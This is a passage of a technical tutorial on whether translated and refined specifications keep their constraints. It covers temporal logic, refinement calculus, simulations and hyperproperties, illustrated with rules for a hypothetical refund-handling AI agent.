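# Verifying That Translated or Compiled Specifications Preserve Their Constraints

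## What it means for a constraint to survive translation

A specification states what a system may and must do. Most specifications are translated out of the language they were first written in. An engineer restates an English requirement as a logical formula, a compiler turns a program into machine code, and a company that deploys an AI agent turns its written policy into software checks or a training signal. Any of these steps can drop a constraint or add an unwanted one, and the change is easy to miss because the new text usually looks reasonable on its own. Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves mathematical statements about programs, has exact definitions of when a translation preserves the constraints.

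Those definitions compare meanings because texts in two different languages have little wording in common. A *semantics* is the rule that assigns a meaning to each text of a language, and for specifications that meaning is usually the set of behaviours the text allows. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines the meaning of a specification for a small program as the set of input–output pairs it admits. Two texts can therefore have the same meaning without sharing a symbol, and changing one character can greatly alter what a text means.

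Input–output pairs don't capture enough about a system that keeps running, because the order of its events matters. A *trace* records that order as the sequence of observable events in one run. A *trace property* is the set of traces that a constraint allows, and a system satisfies the property when every trace it can produce is in that set. Theorists usually treat traces as infinite. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turn a run that stops into an infinite one by repeating its last state forever.

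### A refund agent with three rules

Suppose a shop lets an AI agent handle refund requests under three rules:

- **R1.** The agent never pays more than $100 before a manager approves.
- **R2.** The agent eventually answers every request.
- **R3.** The agent's replies do not reveal whether the customer is on the shop's fraud list.

R1 is a *safety* property, meaning that something bad must never happen. Under Alpern and Schneider's formal definition, every trace that violates a safety property has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into an allowed trace. Once the agent has paid $150 without approval, a manager's signature the next day does not undo the violation.

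R2 is a *liveness* property, which means it requires that something good eventually happens. Every finite beginning has some continuation in the allowed set. For example, a customer who has waited three weeks may still get an answer tomorrow. Watching the agent for a finite time can therefore never show that it has broken R2, which is a problem for a shop that wants to enforce the rule. Adding a deadline ("within two days") makes the rule a safety property, because once the deadline is missed, nothing that happens later can repair the failure.

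Many constraints combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In an elementary version of the argument, let C contain every trace whose finite beginnings all have some continuation in a given property P. C is a safety property, and it contains P. Let L contain every trace except those that are in C but not in P. The traces common to C and L are then exactly those of P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If a beginning has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations fall outside C, so they are in L. A translation can therefore preserve the safety part of a constraint and lose the liveness part, or the reverse.

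R3 constrains the whole set of traces, so it is not a trace property. Suppose a customer on the fraud list writes in, and the agent replies that it needs more time. Whether this reply leaks anything depends on what the agent would have replied to an unlisted customer with the same message; if everyone gets that reply, nothing leaks. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call a constraint on a set of traces a *hyperproperty*.

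### R1 and R2 in temporal logic

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed a logic of time for proving things about programs, partly with operating systems in mind. An operating system is not supposed to halt, so a final result is no test of its correctness; what counts is that every request eventually gets its response. Pnueli called this responsiveness, and R2 is an instance of it. The version now in common use is linear temporal logic (LTL). Its formulas are true or false at a given moment of a trace, and besides the ordinary "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→) it has a handful of operators:

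| Formula | When it is true |
|---|---|
| G x | x holds now and at every later moment |
| F x | x holds now or at some later moment |
| X x | x holds at the next moment |
| x U y ("strong until") | y holds now or at some later moment, and x holds at every moment before that |
| x W y ("weak until") | x U y is true, or x holds forever |

Let *request*, *approve* and *answer* stand for the obvious events and *pay* for a payment of more than $100, all of them concerning one particular refund request. A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at the first moment of the trace. The two rules are then:

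- R1: ¬pay W approve
- R2: G (request → F answer)

The first formula allows no large payment before the approval, and none at all if the approval never comes. The second requires that whenever a request arrives, an answer arrives at that moment or later. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, an online catalogue of common formulas from Specification Patterns, lists the first as "precedence" and the second as "response". R3 stays in words because an LTL formula is evaluated on one trace at a time.

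The restriction to one particular request matters because, if the event names covered all requests, a single approval would permit large payments to every customer, and a single answer would count as a response to every earlier request. Clarkson and Schneider avoid the second problem in their formula for guaranteed service by requiring a response to each specific request.

### The translation diagram

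A translation can be drawn as a square. The source text is at the top left, the target text is at the top right, and the translator is the arrow from one to the other. Below each text is its meaning, and the semantics of each language is the arrow pointing down. The bottom edge is the claimed relation between the two meanings, which a verifier has to establish. *Progress in Formal Verification of Compilers* (Hasp Project, 2024), a set of lecture slides, describes compiler correctness in this form, as the behaviour of the output matching the behaviour of the input, for a suitable definition of "behaviour" and of "matches".

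The simplest relation is inclusion. Let ⟦S⟧ be the set of behaviours that the source allows and ⟦T⟧ the set that the target allows. A translation is *sound* when ⟦T⟧ ⊆ ⟦S⟧, meaning that the source allows every behaviour the target allows. It is *complete* when ⟦S⟧ ⊆ ⟦T⟧, meaning that the target allows every behaviour the source allows. A translation that is both sound and complete has exactly the meaning of its source.

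Soundness protects constraints. Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2019) point out in *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* that, when source and target have the same kind of traces, the target's traces are included in the source's if and only if the translation preserves every trace property. If the target's traces are among the source's, and all the source's traces lie in a property P, then the target's traces lie in P too. Conversely, the source's set of traces, ⟦S⟧, is itself a trace property, which the source trivially satisfies. A translation that preserves every trace property preserves this one, so the target's traces lie in ⟦S⟧. The equivalence does not cover R3, because R3 is not a trace property.

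Writing R1 with the strong until, ¬pay U approve, gives a translation that is sound but not complete. If a customer asks for $40 and gets it without ever coming to a manager's attention, R1 allows the trace, but the new formula excludes it because no approval ever comes. The formula still blocks every forbidden payment, but it also requires a manager for every refund, which adds a liveness demand to a safety rule. People do confuse the two operators. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) found that about half of one class of 57 logic students, and 9 of 11 students from a later class, treated U as if it were W.

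Dropping the G from R2 leaves request → F answer, a translation that is complete but not sound. This formula applies only to a request at the first moment of the trace. Every trace that satisfies R2 also satisfies this formula, but so does the trace of an agent that ignores every later request. A missing G was the most common error when Greenman and colleagues asked people to translate English sentences into LTL. Students got 47% of these translations wrong, and researchers with prior exposure to LTL got 28% wrong, though the researchers' figure comes from only 58 answers.

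Language models also make this kind of mistake. One of Dai and colleagues' examples is a function that should return the largest index at which a list element is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if none exists. Qwen3.6-Flash wrote the correct formula in only 5 of 30 attempts. In 8 others, it wrote the same wrong formula, which accepts every right answer but also accepts −1 when such an index exists. For the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], the right answer is 1, but the wrong formula would also accept a buggy program's answer of −1. If the formula left out the −1 case, it would instead be sound but incomplete.

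Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A self-contradictory formula allows no traces, so it is a sound translation of any specification, and a formula that is true of every trace is a complete one.

Other papers use "sound" and "complete" differently. Logicians call a proof system sound when it proves only truths and complete when it proves all of them, and Pnueli uses the words that way in a theorem about one of his own systems, which is unrelated to translation. Some recent work on AI-written specifications swaps the two terms. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls a specification sound if it does not reject valid implementations and complete if it rejects incorrect ones, and *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) uses the terms the same way. Lahiri's soundness is the inclusion ⟦S⟧ ⊆ ⟦T⟧, which is called completeness here and in Dai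 and colleagues' paper.

### Where an error can enter

A valid proof of the bottom edge doesn't guarantee a correct translation, because the proof assumes that the rest of the square is right. The relation, the meaning assigned to the target, or the meaning assigned to the source may be wrong.

The relation needs care because source and target traces often consist of different events. Suppose the refund policy is about payments in dollars, while the translated system issues bank transfers in cents. Someone must define which transfers match which payments. If the definition ignores amounts and matches any transfer with any payment, then every target trace is related to a source trace in which each payment is $1, which satisfies R1. A machine-checked theorem that every target trace has a related source trace could then hold while the agent sends out $5,000 without approval. Abate and colleagues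 observe that a relation linking every source trace to every target trace makes the correctness theorem true of any compiler, and that some less obvious relations have the same effect. They suggest checking what the relation does to individual constraints by collecting, for a given source property, all target traces that have at least one related source trace in it. This set is the strongest guarantee the theorem gives about the target. When amounts are ignored, the set for R1 contains every target trace, so R1 no longer constrains the target.

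Even when a compiler comes with a proof, its formal model of what the target code means can be wrong. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as its input allows. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) catalogues the places where errors could still get in. One case comes from a variant of CompCert for the KVX processor, which has an instruction that reads memory and returns 0 for a bad address instead of halting. In the formal model, the instruction returned 0 for every address that was invalid in the compiler's own picture of memory. The real processor returns 0 only when its memory hardware rejects the address. The hardware may well accept an address just past the end of a valid block, in which case the instruction returns whatever is stored there. The proofs succeeded with the false model, which the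 developers later corrected.

Current tools depend on similar assumptions. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes CopilotVerifier, which checks monitoring programs after their translation into C. It relies on Clang, an unproved compiler, to determine what the C code means, and users must ensure that a different compiler or different settings do not change the program's behaviour. The engineers in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) use CompCert for nuclear safety software and strictly avoid extensions that lie outside its proof, but they acknowledge that the proof still relies on components it does not cover.

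The source can also be misread, even in C, which has an international standard, because the standard is in English and a compiler needs a formal version. Monniaux and Boulmé give a short program with two arrays named t, one of 3 bytes and one of 4, and a third array whose size is that of t. Under the standard, t refers to the 4-byte array at that point, but CompCert used the 3-byte one and allocated 3 bytes. Even if every later step were correct, the compiler would be translating the wrong program.

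No proof about the target text can detect an error of this kind. Its premises are a formal reading of the source, a formal reading of the target and a relation between them, and they don't include what the writer of the source meant. Suppose two managers both write R1. One means a cap on each payment, and the other means a cap on the total for a request, so that two payments of $60 would need approval. Both get the same formula and the same proof that the software obeys it, but the software is right for only one of them. Dai and colleagues note that when the source is ordinary language, only the user knows the intended meaning. For this reason, Lahiri treats the user as the only authority on whether a specification is correct.

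## Refinement, or replacing a specification with a stricter one

Developers usually rewrite a specification many times, settling a few open choices at each pass, until a computer can run it. Each version should be a *refinement* of the one before, which means that it allows no behaviour the earlier version ruled out and still meets all of the earlier version's obligations. The theory began with programs that start, compute and stop. A behaviour of such a program is a pair of states, one at the start and one at the end, where a *state* assigns a value to each of the program's variables.

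### Weakest preconditions

Edsger Dijkstra defined the meaning of a program by working backwards from its result. A *postcondition* R is a condition that should hold when a program P finishes. The *weakest precondition* wp(P, R) is true in exactly those starting states from which P is certain to finish with R true. For example, if x is an integer, wp(x := x − 1, x ≥ 0) is x ≥ 1. The condition x ≥ 5 would also guarantee the result, but it is stronger than necessary because it excludes 1, 2, 3 and 4.

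*Refinement*, by Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock, gives the rules for Dijkstra's small programming language. In the table, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ⇒ means "implies".

| Program | What it does | wp(program, R) |
|---|---|---|
| skip | nothing | R |
| abort | anything at all, including running forever | false |
| x := E | gives x the value of E | R with E in place of x |
| P; Q | runs P, then Q | wp(P, wp(Q, R)) |
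| P ⊓ Q | runs either P or Q | wp(P, R) ∧ wp(Q, R) |
| if G → P [] H → Q fi | runs a branch whose condition is true, and aborts if neither is | (G ∨ H) ∧ (G ⇒ wp(P, R)) ∧ (H ⇒ wp(Q, R)) |

The rule for ⊓ has both conditions in it because nobody can count on the more convenient choice.

A program Q refines a program P, written P ⊑ Q, when wp(P, R) ⇒ wp(Q, R) for every postcondition R. Q then guarantees everything P guarantees from the same starting state. Equivalently, a free choice between P and Q behaves like P, because Q adds no outcome that P does not already allow.

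*On the Refinement Calculus* (Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner, 1988) gives a small example with two programs, P and Q. P halves x if x is divisible by 2 and divides x by 3 if x is divisible by 3. If x is divisible by both, P may do either. Q halves x if x is divisible by 2 and otherwise divides it by 3, rounding down. From 6, P may end with 3 or 2, while Q always ends with 3. From 7, P has no branch to run and may do anything, while Q ends with 2. Q refines P, and the example shows the two ways a refinement can be stricter, by allowing fewer outcomes and by behaving properly from more starting states.

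### Specifications as programs

The refinement calculus adds specifications to the programming language itself. Morgan's *specification statement* w:[pre, post] means: if pre is true at the start, change only the variables in w and stop with post true. A subscript 0 marks a starting value, so x:[true, x = x₀ + 1] adds 1 to x. Leaving subscripts aside, its weakest precondition is

wp(w:[pre, post], R) = pre ∧ (for all values of w, post ⇒ R).

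The first part is needed because the statement is certain to stop only where pre holds, and the second because post is all that is known about the final values of w, so R has to follow from it. Morgan and colleagues prove that w:[pre, post] ⊑ P holds exactly when P, started with pre true, always stops with post true and leaves the variables outside w unchanged. Meeting a specification is therefore a case of refinement, and the same relation covers every stage from the first specification to the final code.

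Ralph-Johan Back first added specifications to Dijkstra's language in 1978, each consisting of a single condition. In the later 1980s Joseph Morris and Carroll Morgan independently extended the idea to pairs of conditions, which make it possible to write specifications that no program can meet. Marsh (1999), in *Program Refinement using a Universal Law*, credits all three with the refinement calculus and traces the underlying theory of correctness to Tony Hoare and Dijkstra.

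Working directly from the definition would be slow, so Morgan and colleagues prove a collection of laws once and then apply them, much as an engineer uses a table of integrals. The main ones are:

| Law | Before | After | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken the precondition | w:[pre, post] | w:[pre′, post] | pre ⇒ pre′ |
| Strengthen the postcondition | w:[pre, post] | w:[pre, post′] | post′ ⇒ post, given that pre held at the start |
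| Assignment | w:[pre, post] | w := E | pre ⇒ post with E in place of w, and w in place of w₀ |
| Sequence | w:[pre, post] | w:[pre, mid]; w:[mid, post] | mid and post mention no starting values |
| Choice | w:[pre ∧ (G ∨ H), post] | if G → w:[pre ∧ G, post] [] H → w:[pre ∧ H, post] fi | none |
| Loop | w:[inv, inv ∧ ¬G] | do G → w:[inv ∧ G, inv ∧ 0 ≤ v < v₀] od | none |

Two minor laws let a developer declare a new local variable and remove a variable from w.

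Weakening the precondition makes the specification stricter, because the program then has to succeed in more situations. In the loop law, inv is an *invariant*, a condition that holds before and after every pass, and v is a *variant*, a whole number that every pass must lower without taking it below 0. The loop has to end because a whole number can't keep falling forever without going below 0.

The proof of the strengthening law is typical. If post′ implies post, and post implies R, then post′ implies R. So for every R, whenever the old statement's weakest precondition is true, the new statement's is also true.

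### Deriving an integer square root

Morgan and colleagues derive a program that finds the largest whole number whose square does not exceed a given number sq. The specification is

rt:[sq ≥ 0, 0 ≤ rt ∧ rt² ≤ sq < (rt + 1)²].

The plan is to keep the answer between a lower bound rt and an upper bound ru. Let I be the condition 0 ≤ rt < ru ∧ rt² ≤ sq < ru².

1. **Local variable, then strengthen the postcondition.** Declare ru and require rt, ru:[sq ≥ 0, I ∧ rt + 1 = ru]. Putting rt + 1 for ru in the new postcondition gives back the old one.
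2. **Sequence**, with I as the midpoint: rt, ru:[sq ≥ 0, I]; rt, ru:[I, I ∧ rt + 1 = ru].
3. **Assignment**, for the first half: rt, ru := 0, sq + 1. This makes I true, since 0 ≤ sq < (sq + 1)².
4. **Loop**, for the second half, with invariant I and variant ru − rt: do rt + 1 ≠ ru → rt, ru:[I ∧ rt + 1 ≠ ru, I ∧ 0 ≤ ru − rt < ru₀ − rt₀] od.
5. **Local variable, then sequence**, for the loop body. Declare rm and split the work into rm:[I ∧ rt + 1 ≠ ru, I ∧ rt < rm < ru] and rt, ru:[I ∧ rt < rm < ru, I ∧ 0 ≤ ru − rt < ru₀ − rt₀]. The starting values in the last postcondition do no harm here, because the first part changes only rm.
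6. **Assignment**: rm := (rt + ru) div 2. The bounds are at least 2 apart, so the rounded midpoint lies strictly between them.
7. **Choice**: one branch for rm² ≤ sq, which may change only rt, and one for rm² > sq, which may change only ru. One of the two conditions is always true.
8. **Assignment**, in each branch: rt := rm in one and ru := rm in the other. Both keep I true and narrow the gap.

Collecting the pieces gives the program:

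```
var ru;
rt, ru := 0, sq + 1;
do rt + 1 ≠ ru →
    var rm;
    rm := (rt + ru) div 2;
    if rm² ≤ sq → rt := rm
    [] rm² > sq → ru := rm
    fi
od
```

For sq = 10 the bounds go from (0, 11) to (0, 5), (2, 5), (3, 5) and (3, 4), and the answer is 3.

The laws did not supply the idea of halving the gap. Choosing rm := rt + 1 in step 6 would pass the same test and give an equally correct but much slower program. Morgan and colleagues claim that the calculus helps developers avoid trivial mistakes and leaves a record of every decision and its justification, but they don't claim that it makes algorithms easier to discover.

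### Why the steps can be chained

Each step had only to refine the text just before it, and most steps changed only part of that text. Nobody compared the finished program with the original specification. Two properties of ⊑ justify working this way.

Refinement is *transitive*, meaning that if P ⊑ Q and Q ⊑ S, then P ⊑ S. This follows from the definition because implication is transitive. A derivation of any length is therefore sound if every step is correct.

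Refinement is also *monotonic*, which means that replacing a fragment of a program with a refinement of it refines the whole program. Suppose P ⊑ Q and the larger program is P; S. For any postcondition R, wp(P; S, R) is wp(P, wp(S, R)). Since wp(S, R) is a condition on states, it is one of the postconditions that the definition of P ⊑ Q covers, so wp(P, wp(S, R)) ⇒ wp(Q, wp(S, R)). The definition has to cover every postcondition because the surrounding program might rely on a different one from the one the developer had in mind. Morgan and colleagues extend the argument to the other ways of building programs.

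Monotonicity can fail when the surroundings change what a fragment means. The programs x := 0; y := 1 and y := 1; x := 0 are equivalent as long as x and y are different variables. If a procedure call makes x and y two names for the same variable, the first program leaves 1 there and the second leaves 0. Morgan and colleagues treat this old problem, called aliasing, as a loss of monotonicity. Cavalcanti and colleagues give another case from object-oriented languages, where code that uses a component's private parts can break when an improved component no longer has them. Anyone who rewrites a policy clause by clause likewise needs assurance that no other clause depends on the wording of the one that changes.

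Small steps also take effort. Marsh built a prototype tool that replaces the many laws with one general check, so a developer can take steps of any size and leave the proofs for later. However, the developer may have to repeat proofs that a law would have settled once. Marsh also expects that full formal proofs will not be worth the effort for many applications, and that developers will have to rely on inspection instead.

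### Changing the data

A specification often uses mathematical objects that a programming language lacks. Suppose the refund system keeps a set s of requests that a manager has approved. Approving a new request e is written s:[e ∉ s, s = s₀ ∪ {e}]. A programmer would rather keep a list t and add e at the end, which is written t:[e ∉ set t, t = t₀ followed by e], where set t is the set of items in the list. Cavalcanti and colleagues introduce *data refinement* with this pair of operations, though not with the refund example. None of the laws above can relate the two statements directly, because one changes s and the other changes t.

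What is missing is a *linking relation* between the two kinds of data, here s = set t. Substituting set t for s in the original gives t:[e ∉ set t, set t = set t₀ ∪ {e}], and strengthening the postcondition then gives the list version. In the general rule of Morgan and colleagues, A is an operation on the abstract data a, C is the corresponding operation on the concrete data, and J is the linking relation. C data-refines A when, for every condition φ that does not mention the concrete data,

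(there is an a with J ∧ wp(A, φ)) ⇒ wp(C, there is an a with J ∧ φ).

In words, if the concrete data represents some abstract state from which A would guarantee φ, then C must end with data that represents some abstract state in which φ is true.

Every operation must preserve the linking relation, and checking this can expose a mistake that no single operation shows. Suppose managers can also revoke an approval, which removes e from s, and the programmer implements this by deleting the first e in the list t. If t contains request 7 twice, revoking its approval leaves one copy in the list, and the agent can still pay the request. The proof for the revoking operation fails until someone adds "t has no repeats" to the linking relation. Every other operation must then preserve that condition too. Adding a request preserves it only because of the precondition e ∉ set t.

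Abate and colleagues showed that an overly loose link between source and target events can make a compiler theorem worthless. A loose link between hidden data is less dangerous, because data refinement keeps the same visible variables and a bad link between hidden ones normally makes the proof fail. Morgan and colleagues try a link that relates everything to everything, on a program that copies the hidden variable a into a visible variable c. The rule would then require the new program to end with both c = 0 and c ≠ 0, so the proof fails.

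### Forward and backward simulation

For a system that keeps running, refinement means that every trace of the concrete system C is also a trace of the abstract specification A. One can check this by comparing single steps, using a *simulation*, which is a relation between the states of C and the states of A. Simulations come in two kinds.

In a *forward simulation*, every initial state of C is related to an initial state of A. If c is related to a and C can step from c to c′, then A can move from a to some a′ related to c′ while producing the same visible event. For any run of C, one can therefore build a matching run of A step by step from the initial state.

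In a *backward simulation*, the matching run grows from the end towards the beginning. Every state of C has at least one related state of A, and the states of A related to an initial state of C are all initial. Whenever C steps from c to c′, and a′ is related to c′, A can produce the same visible event while moving to a′ from some a related to c. (People who verify compilers also speak of forward and backward simulations, but they mean whether source steps are matched by target steps or the reverse.)

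Suppose the specification decides a request's outcome when it acknowledges the request but announces it later, while the agent acknowledges the request and decides only when it announces the outcome. Both produce the same visible traces, an acknowledgement followed by a payment or a refusal. A forward simulation is impossible because it has to relate the undecided agent to the specification's "will pay" state or its "will refuse" state, and the agent may then do the opposite. A backward simulation can relate the undecided agent to both states and select the right one once the outcome is known.

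A forward simulation can also succeed where a backward simulation fails. Suppose the specification records whether a request came by phone or by email, although nothing later depends on it, and the agent doesn't. A forward simulation can relate the agent's single state to both of the specification's states and follow whichever event occurred. A backward simulation fails because, if it relates the agent's state to "came by phone", it can't match the run in which an email arrived.

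He, Hoare and Sanders proved in *Data Refinement Refined* (1986) that a refinement is correct if either of their two proof methods for data refinement succeeds, and that the two together can prove every correct refinement. Neither method can do so alone. Lynch and Vaandrager's *Forward and Backward Simulations* (1995) defines both kinds of simulation, and hybrids of the two, for concurrent systems with internal actions.

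### Refinement mappings

A simpler kind of proof uses a function. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, describe a system by a state machine, which fixes the allowed steps, and a supplementary property, which normally adds liveness. Part of each state is visible and the rest is internal. A *refinement mapping* from a lower-level specification S₁ to a higher-level S₂ is a function from states to states with four properties:

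- it leaves the visible part of the state unchanged;
- it takes initial states to initial states;
- it takes every step of S₁ to a step of S₂ or to no change at all;
- it takes every behaviour that S₁ allows to one that satisfies the supplementary property of S₂.

If such a mapping exists, every visible behaviour of S₁ is a visible behaviour of S₂. Checking the first three properties involves only single states and single steps. The comparison assumes that both specifications describe visible states in the same terms. In Abadi and Lamport's example, a register should contain −3 and contains the bits 1111100. Those bits mean −3 in one encoding of negative numbers, but −4 in the encoding that most computers use.

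In *Prophecy Made Simple*, Lamport and Merz (2020) compare two specifications of a system that reads integers and outputs their running average. One stores the whole list of inputs, and the other stores only their number and sum. Mapping the list to its length and sum (leaving out an input that still awaits its output) shows that the first specification implements the second. Both allow the same visible behaviour, so the reverse should also be provable, but no function can recover the list from the number and sum, since a count of 2 and a sum of 4 fit both ⟨1, 3⟩ and ⟨2, 2⟩.

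The remedy is a *history variable*, which records past events and affects nothing else. Adding one that stores the inputs makes the mapping easy to define. A *prophecy variable* holds a prediction about the future. In the refund example, the verifier would give the agent a variable that is set to "pay" or "refuse" at the acknowledgement, and would rule out any outcome that differs from it. This removes none of the original behaviours, because each has a correct prediction. The verifier uses both kinds of variable only in the proof.

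Abadi and Lamport prove that such additions are always enough under three conditions. Suppose that S₁ implements S₂ and that:

- S₁ is *machine closed*, meaning that its supplementary property does not rule out any finite beginning that its state machine allows;
- S₂ has *finite invisible nondeterminism*, meaning that any finite portion of a visible behaviour leaves only finitely many possibilities for the internal states;
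- S₂ is *internally continuous*, meaning that one can recognise any complete behaviour it forbids from the visible part, which may be infinite, together with some finite portion of the whole.

Then one can add a history variable and then a prophecy variable to S₁ so that a refinement mapping to S₂ exists.

Abadi and Lamport allow a prophecy variable only finitely many values for each state of the original machine, because otherwise the variable could add a liveness requirement. Their example is a machine that counts 0, 1, 2 and so on, and may stop at any point or never. They add a variable that predicts how many counts remain. If the machine can't count beyond 9, every run has a correct prediction. Without that limit, no natural number is a correct prediction for the run that never stops. Adding the variable therefore rules out that run, so the new machine must eventually stop, which the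 original did not have to do.

Lamport and Merz report that even simple examples were challenging with the original prophecy variables and that they never managed a realistic one. Their replacement predicts which of several actions will come next, and they use it to verify an algorithm for reading a consistent snapshot of shared memory. They also give a completeness result without the two conditions on S₂, based on earlier work by Wim Hesselink. Its proof, however, uses a single constant to predict an entire run, which they think defeats the purpose of reasoning one state at a time. The theorems establish that a suitable mapping exists, but the verifier still has to find one that people can understand.

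### Miracles, endless loops and an agent that pays nobody

The statement w:[true, false] can start in any state and must end in a state where false holds. By the definition above, its weakest precondition is true for every R, because false implies anything. It therefore refines every program and every specification. Morgan and colleagues call it a *miracle*. No computer can run it, because every executable program P satisfies wp(P, false) = false, which Dijkstra called the Law of the Excluded Miracle.

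Miracles can enter a derivation by accident. A developer who wants x:[true, x = 0] might decide that the last instruction will be x := y. This leaves x:[true, y = 0], a fragment that must make y equal to 0 while changing only x. The step is a valid refinement, but no code can implement the fragment. A feasibility test would have caught the mistake. A specification w:[pre, post] is *feasible* if, whenever pre holds, some values of w make post true. Morgan and colleagues deliberately leave this test out of their laws. This makes the laws simpler, which is why the loop law has no side condition, but a developer may notice a mistake later. They accept this because a derivation has to end in executable code, and no executable code refines a miracle. A team that stops at a set of logical rules lacks that protection, because contradictory rules are a sound translation of any policy. The team should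 therefore run the feasibility test itself.

Weakest preconditions require a program to stop in order to rule out endless loops. Hoare's original logic dealt with *partial correctness*, which requires a program to give the right result only if it stops. Morgan and colleagues define the corresponding weaker relation between programs: wp(P, R) ∧ wp(Q, true) ⇒ wp(Q, R) for every R. If Q runs forever, wp(Q, true) is false, so the implication holds whatever P is. Under this relation, a developer could replace the body of the square root loop with skip. The invariant would stay true and the program would still count as correct, even though it would never give an answer. The loop law excludes this because skip does not lower ru − rt.

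State machine specifications have the same gap. Lamport and Merz note that the basic form of their specifications allows a system to halt at any moment. They regard this as a feature because one can state liveness separately. Without a liveness condition, a system that halts immediately implements the specification.

The last case is a refund agent that refuses every request. It complies with R1, the $100 limit on payments without approval. A team could reach this agent through steps that each look cautious: no payment above $50 without approval, then no payment at all without approval, then no payment at all. Each rule refines the one before it, so by transitivity the last rule refines R1.

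Demanding liveness does not help by itself. R2 requires an answer to every request, and a refusal is an answer. The agent even satisfies R3, since every customer gets the same refusal. The fault lies in the specification, which permits refunds but never requires one, and refinement is free to give up anything that is merely permitted. If the shop wants approved refunds to go out, it has to make them an obligation:

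- **R4.** Whenever a manager approves a payment of more than $100, the agent eventually makes it: G (approve → F pay).

The agent that pays nobody now fails, because R4 excludes every trace in which an approval has no payment after it.

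## Constraints that refinement can break

Refinement can break R3, the rule that the refund agent's replies must not reveal whether a customer is on the fraud list. Suppose the shop has two holding replies, "We are looking into it" (A) and "We need more time" (B), and its specification lets the agent send either one to anybody. A customer who gets A learns nothing about their status, because listed and unlisted customers can both get it. A programmer then makes the agent send A to listed customers and B to everyone else. This is a legal refinement because the specification already allowed every run of the new agent, but each reply now reveals whether the customer is on the list.

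Weakest preconditions don't catch the problem. The free choice can be written as v :∈ {A, B}, which sets v to A or B, and h is the reply that the programmer's rule picks. The weakest precondition of the free choice for a postcondition R is that R holds with A in place of v and with B in place of v. R then also holds with h in place of v, which is the weakest precondition of v := h, so the definition of refinement accepts v := h. R describes a single final state, so it cannot express that someone who sees v is unable to work out h. *The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2007) discusses this step as the *Refinement Paradox*.

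### Constraints on the whole set of traces

A trace property is a set of traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. Each member of a hyperproperty H is the complete trace set of one acceptable system, so a system with trace set T satisfies H when T ∈ H. The system satisfies a trace property P when T ⊆ P, so any such P can be rewritten as the hyperproperty that contains every subset of P.

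With the two holding replies, an agent that answers both kinds of customer can send listed customers only A, only B or either, and has the same three options for unlisted customers. The nine possible trace sets all refine the specification that leaves both choices open. R3 holds for only the three in which both kinds of customer can get exactly the same replies. These include the original specification but not the programmer's version.

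A hyperproperty is *subset-closed* if, whenever it contains a trace set, it also contains all of that set's subsets. Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves exactly the subset-closed hyperproperties. If H is subset-closed and contains T, then it contains every T′ ⊆ T, so no refinement of T can break it. If H is not subset-closed, then it contains some T but excludes some T′ ⊆ T, and replacing T with T′ is a legal refinement that breaks H.

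Every trace property is subset-closed in this sense, so refinement preserves R1, R2 and R4. Abate and colleagues point out that ordinary compiler correctness already preserves every subset-closed hyperproperty when source and target have the same kind of traces.

### Which constraints survive

R3 is a form of *noninterference*, which requires that secret inputs not affect what a public observer sees. Clarkson and Schneider compare several precise definitions of it, two of which behave very differently under refinement.

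*Observational determinism* requires any two runs that look alike to the observer at the start to keep looking alike. *Generalized noninterference* allows the system to vary unpredictably, but requires that for any two runs there is a third that combines the secret inputs of the first with the public events of the second. It is a *possibilistic* condition because it depends only on which runs are possible.

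| Constraint | Does refinement preserve it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Observational determinism | Yes | Removing runs can't make two remaining runs differ |
| Generalized noninterference | No | A refinement can remove the required third run |
| The system never outputs all k shares of a secret across all its runs | Yes | Fewer runs can't output more shares |
| From every starting state, some run terminates | No | A refinement can remove the run that terminates |
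| The mean response time in each run is at most 1 second | Yes | This is a trace property |
| The mean response time over all runs is at most 1 second | No | A refinement can remove the fast runs |

Refinement would preserve R3 if the shop wrote it as observational determinism. But the original specification would then violate R3, since two customers who send the same message may get different replies. The shop would have to choose a single reply to each message before refinement starts. *Whither Programs as Specifications* (2019) identifies this as the practical difficulty with subset-closed constraints, because designers leave choices open to postpone details, and the intermediate specifications they would like to use may not satisfy the constraint.

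The fourth row covers rules of the form "it must remain possible to". Suppose the shop requires that a customer can always reach a person. Unlike R4, which specifies what must happen in every run where a manager approves a payment, this rule is satisfied if one suitable run exists, and no LTL formula can express it. A refinement that always keeps the customer with the agent breaks the rule, but it is legal because it removes only optional behaviour.

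Refinement can break constraints on averages for a similar reason. If a system has one run with a response time of 0.2 seconds and another with 1.6 seconds, the mean is 0.9 seconds. A refinement that drops the fast run raises the mean to 1.6 seconds.

In both cases a designer can replace the original rule with a stronger one about each run, such as "whenever a customer asks for a person, one eventually answers" or a maximum response time. Refinement preserves the stronger rule, but that rule excludes some systems that the original would accept.

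### Removing free choices before refining

The largest application of this idea is to seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) that can keep programs in separate partitions. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) proved in *seL4* that no information about a partition's contents reaches another partition except through channels that the configured policy permits. The proof covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C.

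Their condition, *nonleakage*, requires that if two states agree on a partition's contents, on the scheduler's data and on everything from which the policy lets information reach that partition, the partition's contents still agree after both states run for the same number of steps. An earlier proof, which took about 25 person-years, had established that the C code refines an abstract specification. The team could therefore prove nonleakage for the much simpler specification and extend the result to the code, provided that refinement preserves nonleakage.

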